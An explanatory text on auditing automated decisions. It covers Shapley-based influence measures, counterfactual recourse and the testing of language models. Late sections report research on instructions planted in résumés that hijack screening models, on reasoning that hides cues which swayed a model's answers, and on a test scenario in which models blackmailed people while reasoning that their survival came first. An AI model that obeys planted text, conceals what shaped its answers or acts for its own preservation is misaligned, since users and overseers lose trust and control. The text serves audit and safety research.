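The lender's three inputs form only eight subsets, but each additional input doubles that number. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that calculating exact Shapley values is NP-hard in general, which means no known method is fast for every large problem. Analysts therefore usually estimate the values from a random sample of orders and cases.

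Datta and colleagues used 37,000 samples, enough for an estimate to fall within 0.01 of the true value at least 95 percent of the time, regardless of the dataset's size. On an ordinary computer of the time, producing a report on one person took less than 10 seconds for three of their model types, but 42 minutes for the support vector machine, because each query to it was slow.

When queries are slow or limited, the analyst can train an emulator, a faster approximation of the model, and experiment on that. Francom and Nachtsheim of Los Alamos National Laboratory tried this on a ten-input model of metal strength. An emulator trained on 1,000 runs gave about the same Sobol indices as two million runs of the model itself. A standard method that used 1,000 runs directly was unreliable, and it became more accurate than the emulator only after tens of thousands of runs.

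An emulator could help an auditor when a company limits the number of queries. But it adds uncertainty of its own, as Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) caution in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*. An auditor who finds a suspicious influence in the emulator should confirm it with a few queries to the real system.

### When inputs move together

The lender example assumes that the three inputs are independent, but real inputs rarely are. Replacing one at random can therefore produce a combination of values that no real person has. Sliwinski, Strobel and Zick (2017), in *Axiomatic Characterization of Data-Driven Influence Measures for Classification*, give the example of medical data, where an analyst might test a model on records of pregnant men.

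A model will return an answer for an input unlike its training data, but nothing in its training may have shaped that answer. In *Supervising Feature Influence* (2018), Sen, Mardziel and colleagues imagine a lender whose young applicants have low incomes and whose older applicants have high incomes. One model uses only income, another only age, and a third both. All three make nearly the same predictions for real applicants, so accuracy alone gives a developer no reason to prefer one. To tell them apart, an auditor has to test them on unusual applicants, such as young people with high incomes. Sen and colleagues proposed that experts decide the right outcome for such cases and that the developer add them to the training data.

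Sliwinski and colleagues avoided artificial cases by using only a dataset and the decisions in it, without querying the model. As a result, their measure can't distinguish models that make the same decisions on the dataset. If the three credit models made the same decisions, the measure would assign age the same influence in all three, including the one that ignores it.

A compromise is conditional sampling. Where the methods above draw a missing input from the whole population (marginal sampling), conditional sampling draws it from people who resemble the applicant in the inputs already known. That keeps the test cases realistic, but it changes what the result means, as Gnasso (2026) shows in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*. In one simulation, the model was

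Output = 2x₁ + x₃

Each input had a variance of 1. A further input, x₂, had a correlation of 0.8 with x₁, but the model didn't use it. Marginal sampling gave x₂ an importance of 0 and x₁ an importance of 4. With conditional sampling, x₂ alone explained 0.8² × 4 = 2.56 of the output's variance, because it helps to predict x₁, but it added nothing once x₁ was known. Its importance was the average of 2.56 and 0, which is 1.28, and that left 2.72 for x₁.

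Both results are correct. Marginal sampling shows which inputs the model uses, and conditional sampling shows which inputs carry information about its output. In the moving company example, conditional sampling would attribute hiring decisions partly to gender, although the system doesn't use it. An auditor checking whether a system uses a forbidden input should therefore choose marginal sampling and accept some strange test cases. Conditional sampling suits an auditor who wants to know how much the outcomes reveal about gender.

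Very strong correlations cause problems even for conditional sampling. Gnasso calculated confidence intervals that should contain the true importance 95 percent of the time. They came close to that rate when inputs were independent, but for two inputs with a correlation of 0.9, they contained the true value only 73 and 68 percent of the time, and larger samples did not help. Gnasso recommends reporting a single importance for such a pair. The method is practical for dozens of inputs but requires a lot of computation beyond about a hundred.

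When inputs are correlated, Sobol indices also no longer divide the variance into separate shares. Shapley effects still add up to 100 percent, but they can assign a share to an input that has no effect, as Monteiro, Morio and colleagues (2026) point out in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation*. They study whether an engineering system crosses a failure threshold, which resembles a lender's cutoff. Earlier methods for this problem typically handled fewer than ten correlated inputs. Their method is meant for more, and it reuses one existing sample of failures instead of running the model again.

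### Different comparisons and different models

An input's influence also depends on whom the applicant is compared with. Ana's values come from comparing her with all applicants. The lender could instead compare her only with the applicants it approved, who all have steady incomes and clean payment histories and whose scores average 95 points.

| Compared with | Average score | Income | Payments | Residence |
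|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 45 | +22.5 | −22.5 | +5 |
| Approved applicants | 95 | 0 | −50 | +5 |

Income's influence drops to zero in the second comparison because Ana's income doesn't distinguish her from the people who got loans. This comparison is more useful for explaining why she was refused, but the lender could publish either one and call it the influence of income, so readers can't interpret a report that doesn't name its comparison population.

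In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 21 of 25 practitioners said they had often seen methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. The methods might name different top inputs, rank them differently, or differ on whether an input counted for or against the prediction. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) attributes most of the disagreement to the methods measuring effects in different ways, not to some explanations being better than others.

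*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that a disagreement between two methods is informative only if both explain the same output, use the same comparison cases, and fill in missing inputs the same way. An auditor should check these three conditions before deciding that one method is wrong.

Even a single method can score inputs differently for models that are equally good. According to *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026), models of different types can agree on their predictions and still have different SHAP values. Retraining the same type of model can have a similar effect. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) describe a credit model that uses an applicant's income and debt-to-income ratio, which are strongly correlated. When the model is trained 20 times with only the random starting point changed, income can rank as more important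 in about half the runs and the ratio in the other half. The researchers found unstable rankings in 68 percent of 77 public datasets.

They also gave a computer-checked proof that no ranking can avoid this problem entirely. If two equally good models rank income and the debt ratio in opposite orders, a ranking must either be wrong about one of the models or change when the lender retrains, unless it declares a tie. Caraker and colleagues therefore recommend averaging the influences over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties where no clear order emerges.

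That is good advice for anyone who wants to know which inputs generally predict repayment. It is less helpful to Ana, because her refusal came from one particular model, and the average would describe 25 models, most of which had never been used to assess an applicant.

### An impossibility theorem and the replies to it

People often use influence measures to predict how a model would respond to a change. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that many popular measures can be useless for this purpose. Their theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its values add up to the difference between this case's output and the average output for the comparison cases, as Ana's add up to 5. It is linear if each input's value for the sum of two models equals the sum of its values for the separate models.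 SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a common method for neural networks, have both properties.

The theorem also requires a model that is flexible enough to behave one way near the case in question and another way farther off, and comparison cases that lie outside that neighborhood. Neural networks easily meet the first requirement. Under these conditions, suppose someone sees only the influence values and has to say whether a small increase in an input would raise the output. Whatever rule they follow, in the worst case

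P(they say "rises" | it rises) ≤ P(they say "rises" | it does not rise)

This is no better than guessing. A model with a single input, weekly income, shows why. Half of the comparison applicants earn $200 and half $800.

| Weekly income | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | 20 | 20 |
| $500 | 60 | 60 |
| $550 | 65 | 55 |
| $800 | 70 | 70 |

In both models, the comparison applicants average 45 points and an applicant who earns $500 scores 60, so by completeness the influence of income must be +15. Yet a $50 raise would help the applicant under model A and hurt them under model B. Linearity extends the problem to models with many inputs, because functions like these can be part of a larger sum.

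The theorem limits what a reader can infer from the values produced by a method that has both completeness and linearity. It describes the worst case, so the values may still be informative about a particular model. Caraker and colleagues are wrong to summarize the theorem as showing that the two properties can't coexist, since SHAP has both.

If the model is known to be linear, the influence values show the direction of each effect. For extremely small changes, the gradient gives the direction. Anyone with black-box access can also query the model repeatedly with inputs similar to the case and see which way the output moves.

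Conditional sampling addresses the separate problem of unrealistic test cases, though it is sometimes presented as a remedy for this one. With only one input, there is nothing to condition on, so models A and B would still get the same value.

Another response is to measure the influence of groups of inputs. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that assigning influence to single inputs fails even for very simple functions if they contain one group of correlated inputs, and that assigning it to groups can succeed. But grouping can hide information an applicant needs. If the lender groups income with payments, Ana's influences of +22.5 and −22.5 add up to zero, and the report no longer shows that the missed payment lost her the loan.

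The most direct reply is to choose a test that fits the question. An auditor can randomize residence to find out whether the lender uses it, or measure each input's influence on the gap between groups to find out what creates that gap. Ana wants to know whether a clean payment history would have got her the loan. One more query, with P changed from 0 to 1, shows that it would have, because her score is then 100 and the lender approves her.

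## Finding the change that would reverse a decision

Finding the change that would have got Ana her loan took one query, because the lender asks only three yes/no questions. With 40 inputs, many of them amounts of money, finding it requires a search. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes a general way to search for such a change. The result is a counterfactual explanation, which states how the inputs would have had to differ for the decision to change. In the paper's example, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000 and adds that it would have approved the loan if the applicant's income had been £45,000.

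A lender can tell an applicant what change would have reversed its decision without revealing its model's formula or other internals. Wachter and colleagues wanted such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time. The European Union's highest court has since accepted, in principle, that describing how different data would have affected the result can help explain a decision.

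### The nearest case with a different outcome

The search starts from the applicant's inputs, x, and looks for a changed version, x′, that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's output for the changed inputs, and y′ is the output the applicant wants. The first term penalizes missing that target. The second is the distance between the changed inputs and the applicant's real ones, which keeps the search from returning inputs that describe a completely different person. λ sets the weight of the first term, and the search raises λ until the output is close enough to the target.

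In Ana's case, the output is the decision (1 for approval, 0 for refusal), and the distance is the number of answers that change. The totals below use λ = 10.

| Change to Ana's application | Score | Decision | Penalty for missing the target | Distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | refuse | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| No steady income | 10 | refuse | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Short residence | 40 | refuse | 10 | 1 | 11 |
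| No missed payments | 100 | approve | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| No missed payments and short residence | 90 | approve | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Clearing the missed payment has the lowest total, and no other single change gets her approved. If λ were only 0.5, changing nothing would have the lowest total, 0.5, so the search has to keep raising λ.

The choice of output matters here too. If the target were a score of exactly 70, the formula would penalize a score of 100, which is 30 points too high, more than Ana's 50, which is 20 points too low, and the search would recommend no change. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026) uses the same two terms but counts any score at or above the threshold as a success.

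Distance is harder to define when the inputs have different units. Wachter and colleagues suggested dividing the change in each input by a measure of how much that input usually varies:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of input k, the typical gap between a person's value and the median. If incomes typically differ from the median by £10,000 and credit card counts typically differ by one, a £10,000 raise counts as much as one more card. Adding up absolute differences also tends to produce answers that change only a few inputs, which are easier to explain.

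To test the effect of the distance measure, Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They then searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. For a student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, the search using a plain squared distance proposed a grade average of 8.4, which is impossible. Grade averages vary over a much smaller range than exam scores, so this counted as a modest change. With the scaled distance, the search left the grade average unchanged and proposed an exam score of 34.9.

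For the two Black students in the example, the search proposed a higher exam score and being white. Nobody can act on the change of race, but it is evidence that the model's predictions depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because it covers only some of the inputs that affect the result. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* holds protected traits fixed during the search. That produces more useful advice, but an auditor looking for discrimination would also want to run the search without this restriction.

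### When no possible change would help

Ana would have got the loan without the missed payment, whether or not she can do anything about it. Recourse is a change that a person can make to get a different decision. If the missed payment is an error, Ana has recourse because she can ask for a correction. If she did miss the payment and the lender will always count it, she has no recourse, even though the explanation is correct.

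American lenders must give reasons for refusing an applicant, and they typically pick the inputs with the highest scores from a tool such as SHAP. These reasons may not show the applicant how to get approved, a problem that Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) call "reasons without recourse" in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*. For one applicant refused by a model trained on credit data, none of the top four inputs was useful as advice. The applicant could not change some of them, such as age, and changing any of the others alone would not have reversed the decision. Monthly income and having multiple credit lines, which were not among the four, could have reversed it.

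*Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for testing whether a person has any recourse. The method uses rules about which changes are possible to list every application the person could reach, then queries the model on each one. If Ana's missed payment is permanent, she can still lose her steady income or move away, so she can reach scores of 50, 40, 10 and 0. None of these is enough, which proves that she has no recourse. The method needs only black-box access, but it works only for inputs with a limited number of possible values.

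Kothari and colleagues studied data about applicants for home-equity credit and found that between 22 and 31 percent of the people refused, depending on the model, had no possible change that would get them approved. XGBoost had the lowest figure and a random forest the highest, but they were about equally accurate, so a lender could have spared some applicants a permanent refusal by choosing XGBoost. The true figures may be higher, because the study's rules about what applicants could change covered only limits that apply to everyone, and individuals face others.

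The researchers also tested DiCE, a popular tool for generating counterfactuals. With the XGBoost model, it suggested impossible changes to 42.1 percent of the people refused and no changes to another 42.7 percent, although about half of this second group did have recourse. Only the remaining 15 percent received suggestions they could have followed.

An auditor who checks one person at a time can still miss people who apply later. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (2025) describes a method that checks a whole group at once, such as everyone of a given age and gender. It needs the model and a description of the group but no personal data. For 37.4 percent of the 155 groups tested in the home-equity data, an auditor who checked only the people in the training data would have wrongly concluded that everyone in the group had recourse. "Everyone" here covers every combination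 of inputs that the rules allow, some of which may be rare among real applicants.

### When one change brings another

A search that treats inputs as independent might suggest an impossible change, such as keeping a bank account open for two more years without getting older. Kothari and colleagues prevent this with rules that link inputs, so that a longer account history also means a higher age. With only simple rules, such as allowing some inputs only to increase, about 99 percent of the people refused by one of the home-equity models appeared to have recourse. Adding the links reduced this to 78 percent.

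The searches in *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* found, for every applicant, a change that reversed the decision. Such high success rates warrant caution because they depend on which changes the search allows.

Some effects are only probable. A degree often leads to a higher income, for instance, but not always. Causal recourse deals with this by looking for an action instead of a new set of inputs. In the notation of König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, it finds the cheapest action a for which

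P(approval | x, do(a)) ≥ t

The term do(a) means that the person carries out the action and everything it affects changes too. The required chance of success is t. Suppose Ana's lender raises its threshold to 95, and an applicant has a clean payment history and a long residence but no steady income. If nothing else changed, a steady job would raise the applicant's score from 40 to 100. But if the only available job is in another town, moving there loses the applicant the 10 points for residence. The applicant then scores 90 and is refused again.

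Predicting such effects requires a causal model, a description of which inputs affect which others. Wachter and colleagues chose not to use one because an accurate causal model is hard to build and harder to explain to the public. They were also thinking of people who use counterfactuals to look for errors in their files, and correcting a false entry doesn't usually change anything else about the person. Leaving out the causal model is a more serious problem when counterfactuals are used as advice about what to do next.

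### Several equally near answers

Suppose the lender lowers its threshold to 30. An applicant who answers no to all three questions could now get a loan with either a steady income, for a score of 40, or a clean payment history, for a score of 30. Each option requires changing only one answer, so the formula doesn't determine which to report. If the lender reports only one, it may be the one that is harder for this applicant to achieve.

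Wachter and colleagues suggested starting the search from several random points and reporting the different answers it finds. Cheon and colleagues instead give each input a responsiveness score:

Responsiveness = possible changes to this input that reverse the decision / all possible changes to this input

In their example, a model refuses a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor. It would approve the same person with two loans or none but, oddly, not with one, so the number of loans has a score of 2/3. Adding a guarantor always works, so it has a score of 1. For the real-data applicant whose four SHAP reasons were no help, having multiple credit lines also scored 1.

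The score covers one input at a time, so, like the single-input measure of Datta and colleagues, it misses cases where the applicant has to change two inputs at once. Every input then scores 0, and Cheon and colleagues recommend warning people that they may need to make several changes together. *Local Stability of Rankings* (2026) looks for minimal combinations of changes without deciding in advance how difficult each one is, so applicants can judge that for themselves.

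### Reapplying to a changed system

People need time to pay off debts or finish a degree, and the advice may no longer work by the time they have done so. In *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024) simulated this with loan data to which they added trends, such as fluctuating incomes. The model stayed the same while the applicants' circumstances changed. The table shows how often the recommended changes led to approval at three points in the simulation.

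| Type of advice | Step 50 | Step 60 | Step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats inputs as independent | 92% | 46% | 13% |
| Causal, with a large safety margin | 78% | 60% | 39% |
| Causal, with a forecast of the trend | 82% | 89% | 72% |

The forecasting method did better because it recommended changes to income, the input with the trend, while the others concentrated on savings. But its results at step 100 varied widely between runs, and it was not always the best. On data about criminal reoffending, it underestimated the trend and ended at 78 percent, compared with 87 percent for an ordinary causal method. Asking for new advice later doesn't solve the problem, because the new change also takes time.

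Advice can also fail because too many people follow it. If a university has two places, and two rejected candidates raise their scores to last year's cutoff, one stronger newcomer will keep one of them out again. Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues (2025) simulated this kind of competition in *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse*. When the advice was to reach the most recent cutoff, only about 40 percent of the people who carried it out and reapplied succeeded.

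Their solution is a program that learns from repeated simulations how high a score to recommend so that the advice stays valid for a set number of rounds. It can make the advice reliable for 95 percent of those who follow it, but only by recommending bigger changes, which fewer people manage. The longer the advice has to stay valid, the fewer people succeed in following it. A lender with a fixed threshold and enough money for everyone who passes it wouldn't have this problem, but universities and employers usually do.

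### Improving the applicant or only the score

Lenders and employers also retrain their models, and the new training data includes people who followed the advice. König and colleagues describe a company that uses a model to choose candidates for software engineering interviews. The model has learned that good candidates often have a master's degree or a lot of activity on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. A rejected candidate could earn the degree, or install a tool that posts meaningless updates to GitHub every day. The tool takes far less effort, so a search for the nearest counterfactual may well suggest installing it.

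The main objection to telling people which change would reverse a decision is that they may game the score, raising it without affecting what it is meant to predict. A change that makes the person better qualified is called improvement, and the formula that Wachter and colleagues proposed doesn't distinguish it from gaming. In hiring, gaming hurts the company, which interviews worse candidates, and it can hurt the candidates too. Once enough of them have inflated their GitHub activity, a retrained model ignores it and rejects the people who followed the advice.

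The reply is that a developer can choose inputs that people can't improve cheaply without improving themselves, which is how Diakopoulos saw the criteria for credit. If the available inputs don't guarantee this, the search can. Improvement-focused recourse replaces the condition about approval with one about the real outcome:

P(qualified | x, do(a)) ≥ t

König and colleagues compared the three types of advice in simulations, including one based on real data about college grades. They retrained the model on data in which a third of the cases came from people who had followed the advice. In the college simulation, the acceptance rate then fell by nearly 80 percent for people who followed ordinary counterfactuals or causal recourse, but stayed the same for those who followed improvement-focused advice. The researchers had deliberately made gaming the easier option, so the experiment shows what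 happens when a shortcut exists but does not measure how often real systems have one.

Which side is right depends on whether the action changes a cause of the outcome or only a sign of it. A steady income helps people repay loans, so an applicant who follows advice to find a steady job becomes more likely to repay. Living at one address for a long time may be a sign of a settled life, but a person who delays a move to please the lender is no more likely to repay. A clean payment history can come from either kind of action. Ana can pay her bills on time, which is hard to fake, or she could try to get an accurate record of a missed payment deleted. A lender could avoid the problem by dropping every input that is only a sign, but König and colleagues warn that its predictions might become much less accurate.

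Another of their examples shows that even advice to change a cause can fail after retraining. Half the applicants for a job have a degree, and 55 percent of those are qualified. The company accepts any group in which at least half are qualified, so it accepts everyone with a degree. It rejects applicants with neither a degree nor any GitHub activity, none of whom are qualified, and advises them to get a degree. Getting one makes only 18 percent of them qualified.

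Now suppose the company retrains its model on 80 people from the original population and 20 who followed the advice. Of the 80, 40 have degrees and 22 of those are qualified. Of the 20, all of whom now have degrees, about 4 are qualified. So 26 of the 60 people with degrees are qualified, or 43 percent, and the new model rejects everyone with a degree, including those who had one from the start. The company could have avoided this by estimating the chance that a degree would make these applicants qualified, and not recommending one when that chance was 18 percent.

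## Testing language models by changing what they read

Ana's lender asks three questions, so anyone testing its formula knows every input and can try all eight combinations. Suppose the lender instead asks applicants for a letter, and a language model reads it and answers "approve" or "refuse". A tester can still change the letter and compare the answers, but no longer has a list of things to change. If each word of a 300-word letter had just one possible substitute, there would be about 10⁹⁰ versions. The tester has to choose between swapping a word, deleting a sentence and rewriting a paragraph, and any of these may change several things at once, as changing a name does.

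The letter is also only part of what the model reads. The lender adds instructions that applicants never see, usually called a system prompt, and its software may add retrieved documents, such as Ana's credit file. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) divides the text that reaches a résumé-screening model into the hiring rule, the user's permissions, the user's request and the résumé. The model receives all of it as text and may follow an instruction wherever it appears. Without protections, instructions planted in a résumé succeeded about 96 percent of the time. Marking which text came from the candidate and stating who could change the rules reduced the success rate to below 6 percent.

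A tester who can only write letters measures the combined effect of the model and hidden text that the lender can edit at any time. If the lender adds a sentence telling the model to be careful with newcomers, the same letter may get a different answer even though the model hasn't changed. To interpret or repeat a test, an auditor needs the full text that the model received.

### Separating an effect from chance

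The lender's formula always gives the same application the same score, but a language model may answer the same prompt differently each time. It builds its answer piece by piece, choosing each piece according to probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choices are. At zero, the model always takes the most probable next piece. Even then, answers can vary because the computer may group requests differently, which changes how it rounds its calculations. If that changes an early piece, the rest of the answer can change too.

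Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, sent models identical requests to measure how often they repeated a score. Llama 3.1 8B, with its temperature at zero, did so 97.3 percent of the time. For three Anthropic models whose temperature the researchers couldn't set, the figure ranged from 34.8 percent for Haiku to 55.6 percent for Fable. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that when the temperature is above zero, variation in the calculations matters most for words with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8 and hardly at all near 0 or 1. Close decisions are therefore the hardest to repeat, and they are also the most likely to change when the letter is slightly different.

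Suppose a tester wants to know whether it hurts Ana to mention that she recently moved. The tester submits her letter 20 times with that sentence and 20 times without it. The model approves the first version 12 times (60 percent) and the second 15 times (75 percent). The standard error of the difference is

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 20 + 0.75 × 0.25 / 20) ≈ 0.15

The difference is also 0.15, so chance could easily have produced it. With 400 runs of each version and the same approval rates, the standard error would be 0.03, so chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

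Running each version of the letter once would be almost useless. Deleting the sentence raises the approval rate from 60 to 75 percent, yet one run of each version gives different answers 0.60 × 0.25 + 0.40 × 0.75 = 45 percent of the time. Two runs of the original letter differ slightly more often, 2 × 0.60 × 0.40 = 48 percent of the time. The tester therefore has to run each version many times and compare approval rates, rather than count changed answers.

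The same precaution applies to claims about the models themselves. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) tested three models ten times at each of the settings that control how much they reason before answering. After accounting for variation between runs, it found no reliable differences in quality between settings.

Even 400 runs of Ana's letter show only how the model treats that letter. To learn about applicants in general, the tester needs many letters and has to divide a limited number of queries between new cases and repeats. Morla and colleagues calculated that 36 cases with three repeats would detect a moderate effect about as reliably as 50 cases with two, using a similar number of queries. They preferred three repeats because these also give a better estimate of the random variation.

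### Wording, order and format

Some changes to a prompt should not affect a model's answers. In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) gave 12 models the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions in 26 ways, varying the order of the options, the method of scoring, and details of the prompt's format, such as whether the options were labeled with letters or digits. Gemma 4 31B's scores ranged from 31 to 89 percent across these variations.

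In the standard setup, the 12 models answered an average of 75 percent of the questions correctly. The share they answered correctly every time was 60 percent when the order of the options varied, 40 percent when the format varied, and 31 percent when the scoring method varied. One scoring method uses the answer the model writes, and the other uses the option to which the model assigns the highest probability. The choice of scoring method, which does not change what the model reads, therefore had the largest effect.

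Four models each came first in at least one of the 26 setups, but two of them did so only once, one by a single question and the other by three. Still, a buyer who compares two similar models in only one setup could easily choose the one that would lose in another reasonable setup.

Rewording the prompt also caused large swings in an older model, Llama 2 70B from 2023, for which *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts. But on a task that involved writing test cases for software, rewording changed GPT-4.1's accuracy by only one to three points, according to *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?* (2025). Rewording also made no detectable difference to the racial gap in Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring ratings. A tester can't assume either result for a new system and has to try several wordings.

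Repeating one prompt won't reveal whether a model is sensitive to wording. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models selected genes for further study from identical data. Each prompt gave nearly the same selection every time, but two similar prompts led to different selections. The prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so the models may partly have been responding to a real difference in the instructions. It is often hard to tell whether two wordings mean exactly the same thing.

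The order of the material is easier to vary without changing its meaning. Roy and colleagues showed four models a stronger and a weaker résumé and asked which was better. All four chose the stronger one more often when it came second, and two, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Nemotron 3 Ultra, chose it less than half the time when it came first. But in the résumé experiment *Beyond the Name*, the models mostly picked whichever candidate came first when they had to choose. Since the direction of the effect varies, a tester can't apply a standard correction for position and should submit every pair in both orders.

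The form of the answer also determines which effects are visible. Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé and ran each version 20 times. MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5, but it shortlisted the candidate every time. A tester who looked only at the decisions would have found no effect, as with residence in the lender's formula.

### Testing the reasons a model gives

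Unlike the lender's formula, a language model can explain itself in words. Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The explanation may sound plausible but not be faithful, meaning that it doesn't name what influenced the answer. A tester can check by adding a cue to the prompt, seeing whether the answer changes, and then looking for the cue in the explanation.

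*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces this test to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The models' answers shifted toward the suggestion, but their explanations didn't mention it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tried six kinds of cue on models trained to reason at length. When a cue changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent.

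Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a cue and then again with cues that pointed to a wrong option. If the answer moved to that option, another model judged whether the reasoning had relied on the cue:

Acknowledgment rate = changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the cue / all changed answers

The overall rate was 69.7 percent, with individual models ranging from 39.7 percent for Seed 1.6 Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale. The rate also depended heavily on the cue.

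| What the cue claimed | Answers changed | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A data label lists this as the correct answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The grading software expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorization | 3,232 | 79.4% |

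The lowest rate is also the least certain, because Young ran each version only once. Each cue appeared in 5,976 runs. If 6 percent of answers would have changed when the question was repeated without the cue, and a third of those changed to the suggested option, chance would account for about 120 of the 650 changes in the first row. An explanation need not mention a cue that had no effect, so counting these cases would make the model's explanations look less faithful than they were.

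DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent in Young's test, nearly twice Anthropic's figure. Young gives three likely reasons: the new cues were more explicit, the model may have been updated, and the judge may have counted acknowledgments more generously. The choice of judge affects the score, since a second method of judging Young's cases gave 82.6 percent instead of 69.7. The two studies therefore don't show that models became more faithful between 2025 and 2026.

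A cruder keyword count found the cue in about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93 percent of its chains of thought and in none of its final answers. An applicant who received only the final answer would miss most of these acknowledgments.

### Cues that arrive through a tool

Models increasingly find information for themselves, by searching a user's email, for example. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, asked 15 models about subjects such as a county's vote on resettling refugees and gave them evidence of the user's own views. The evidence was either in the user's message or in the results of a software tool, and it either stated the views or left the model to infer them. The researchers then checked whether the reasoning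 said that the model was tailoring its answer to the user:

Unacknowledged rate = share of answers that match the user's view × (1 − share of those that admit tailoring)

If half the answers match and the reasoning doesn't admit tailoring in 40 percent of those, the rate is 0.5 × 0.4 = 20 percent. In all 15 models, the rate was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the evidence came from a tool. The reasoning also admitted tailoring less often when the model had to infer the user's views.

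Some of these matches may be accidental. Each question had two sides, and the answers matched the user's view 43 to 58 percent of the time. Gema and colleagues counted only cases where the model was uncommitted without the evidence, but a model that then took a side for some other reason would still match fairly often. If tool results influence models less, more of their matches would be accidental, and even faithful reasoning would contain fewer admissions.

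Instructing the models to report how each source had shaped their answer did not reliably help. The difference between tool results and user messages shrank in seven models and grew in four. In four of the seven, it shrank mainly because the models became worse at reporting the influence of the user's message. A second model, GPT-5.6 Luna, detected tailoring from the transcripts with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.73. Giving it the reasoning as well as the answer raised the AUROC by at most 0.02.

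### What a missing mention proves

If repeated runs show that a cue changed the answer but the explanation doesn't mention it, the explanation is incomplete. Ana couldn't rely on it to rule out that her recent move counted against her. Researchers disagree about whether the omission also makes the explanation unfaithful.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that any short account of a model's calculations has to leave things out. If that is why a model doesn't mention a cue, the cue should appear in some explanations when the model tries repeatedly. When the cue was a professor's suggestion, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations from Gemma 3 4B mentioned it was close to 90 percent. The chance stayed below 50 percent for two other small models, and repetition hardly helped with cues hidden in data labels or visual marks. The result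 is a good reason not to treat every omission as deception, but an applicant gets only one explanation, which may still leave out the cue.

Written reasoning that doesn't mention a cue can still contribute to the answer. Zaman and Srivastava took chains of thought that hadn't mentioned a cue and replaced them with three dots. In many of their tests, this changed more than 20 percent of the answers, so the reasoning had been contributing to those answers.

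Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) showed in *Thought Branches* how a cue can influence a model's answer through reasoning that never mentions it. They ran a model on each question 100 times with a professor's suggested answer and 100 times without it, and kept 40 questions on which the suggestion raised the share of answers matching it by more than ten percentage points. For each question, they took a chain of thought that had reached the suggested answer without mentioning the professor. They then gave the model the question without the suggestion and had it continue from the opening sentences of that reasoning.

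The model gave the suggested answer more often as it received more of the borrowed reasoning. The increase was usually gradual, and no single sentence caused it. The suggestion had affected many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. A person could check each step of the reasoning and still not learn that a professor's opinion had influenced it.

A model can also mention a cue that it did not use. According to *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), making a model acknowledge cues more often may therefore not make it more faithful. A model that acknowledges planted cues may still omit influences that nobody planted. Macar and colleagues report that models almost never mention a candidate's ethnicity or gender as a reason for their hiring decisions, even where these affect the decisions.

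### When the output is an action

An AI agent may send an email, approve a loan or move a patient up the queue, so a tester should record what it does as well as what it writes. Macar and colleagues tested the reasons four models gave in a fictional scenario in which models sometimes resorted to blackmail. The models' reasoning included statements that their own survival came first, which looks like a motive for the blackmail.

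To test whether statements about survival influenced the models' behavior, the researchers deleted such a sentence from the reasoning and let the model continue from that point 100 times. Models often repeat a deleted idea later, so the researchers examined continuations in which it never reappeared. The models behaved almost exactly as before. Removing sentences that laid out a plan had a larger effect. An investigator who only read the reasoning could therefore have attributed the behavior to the wrong part of it.

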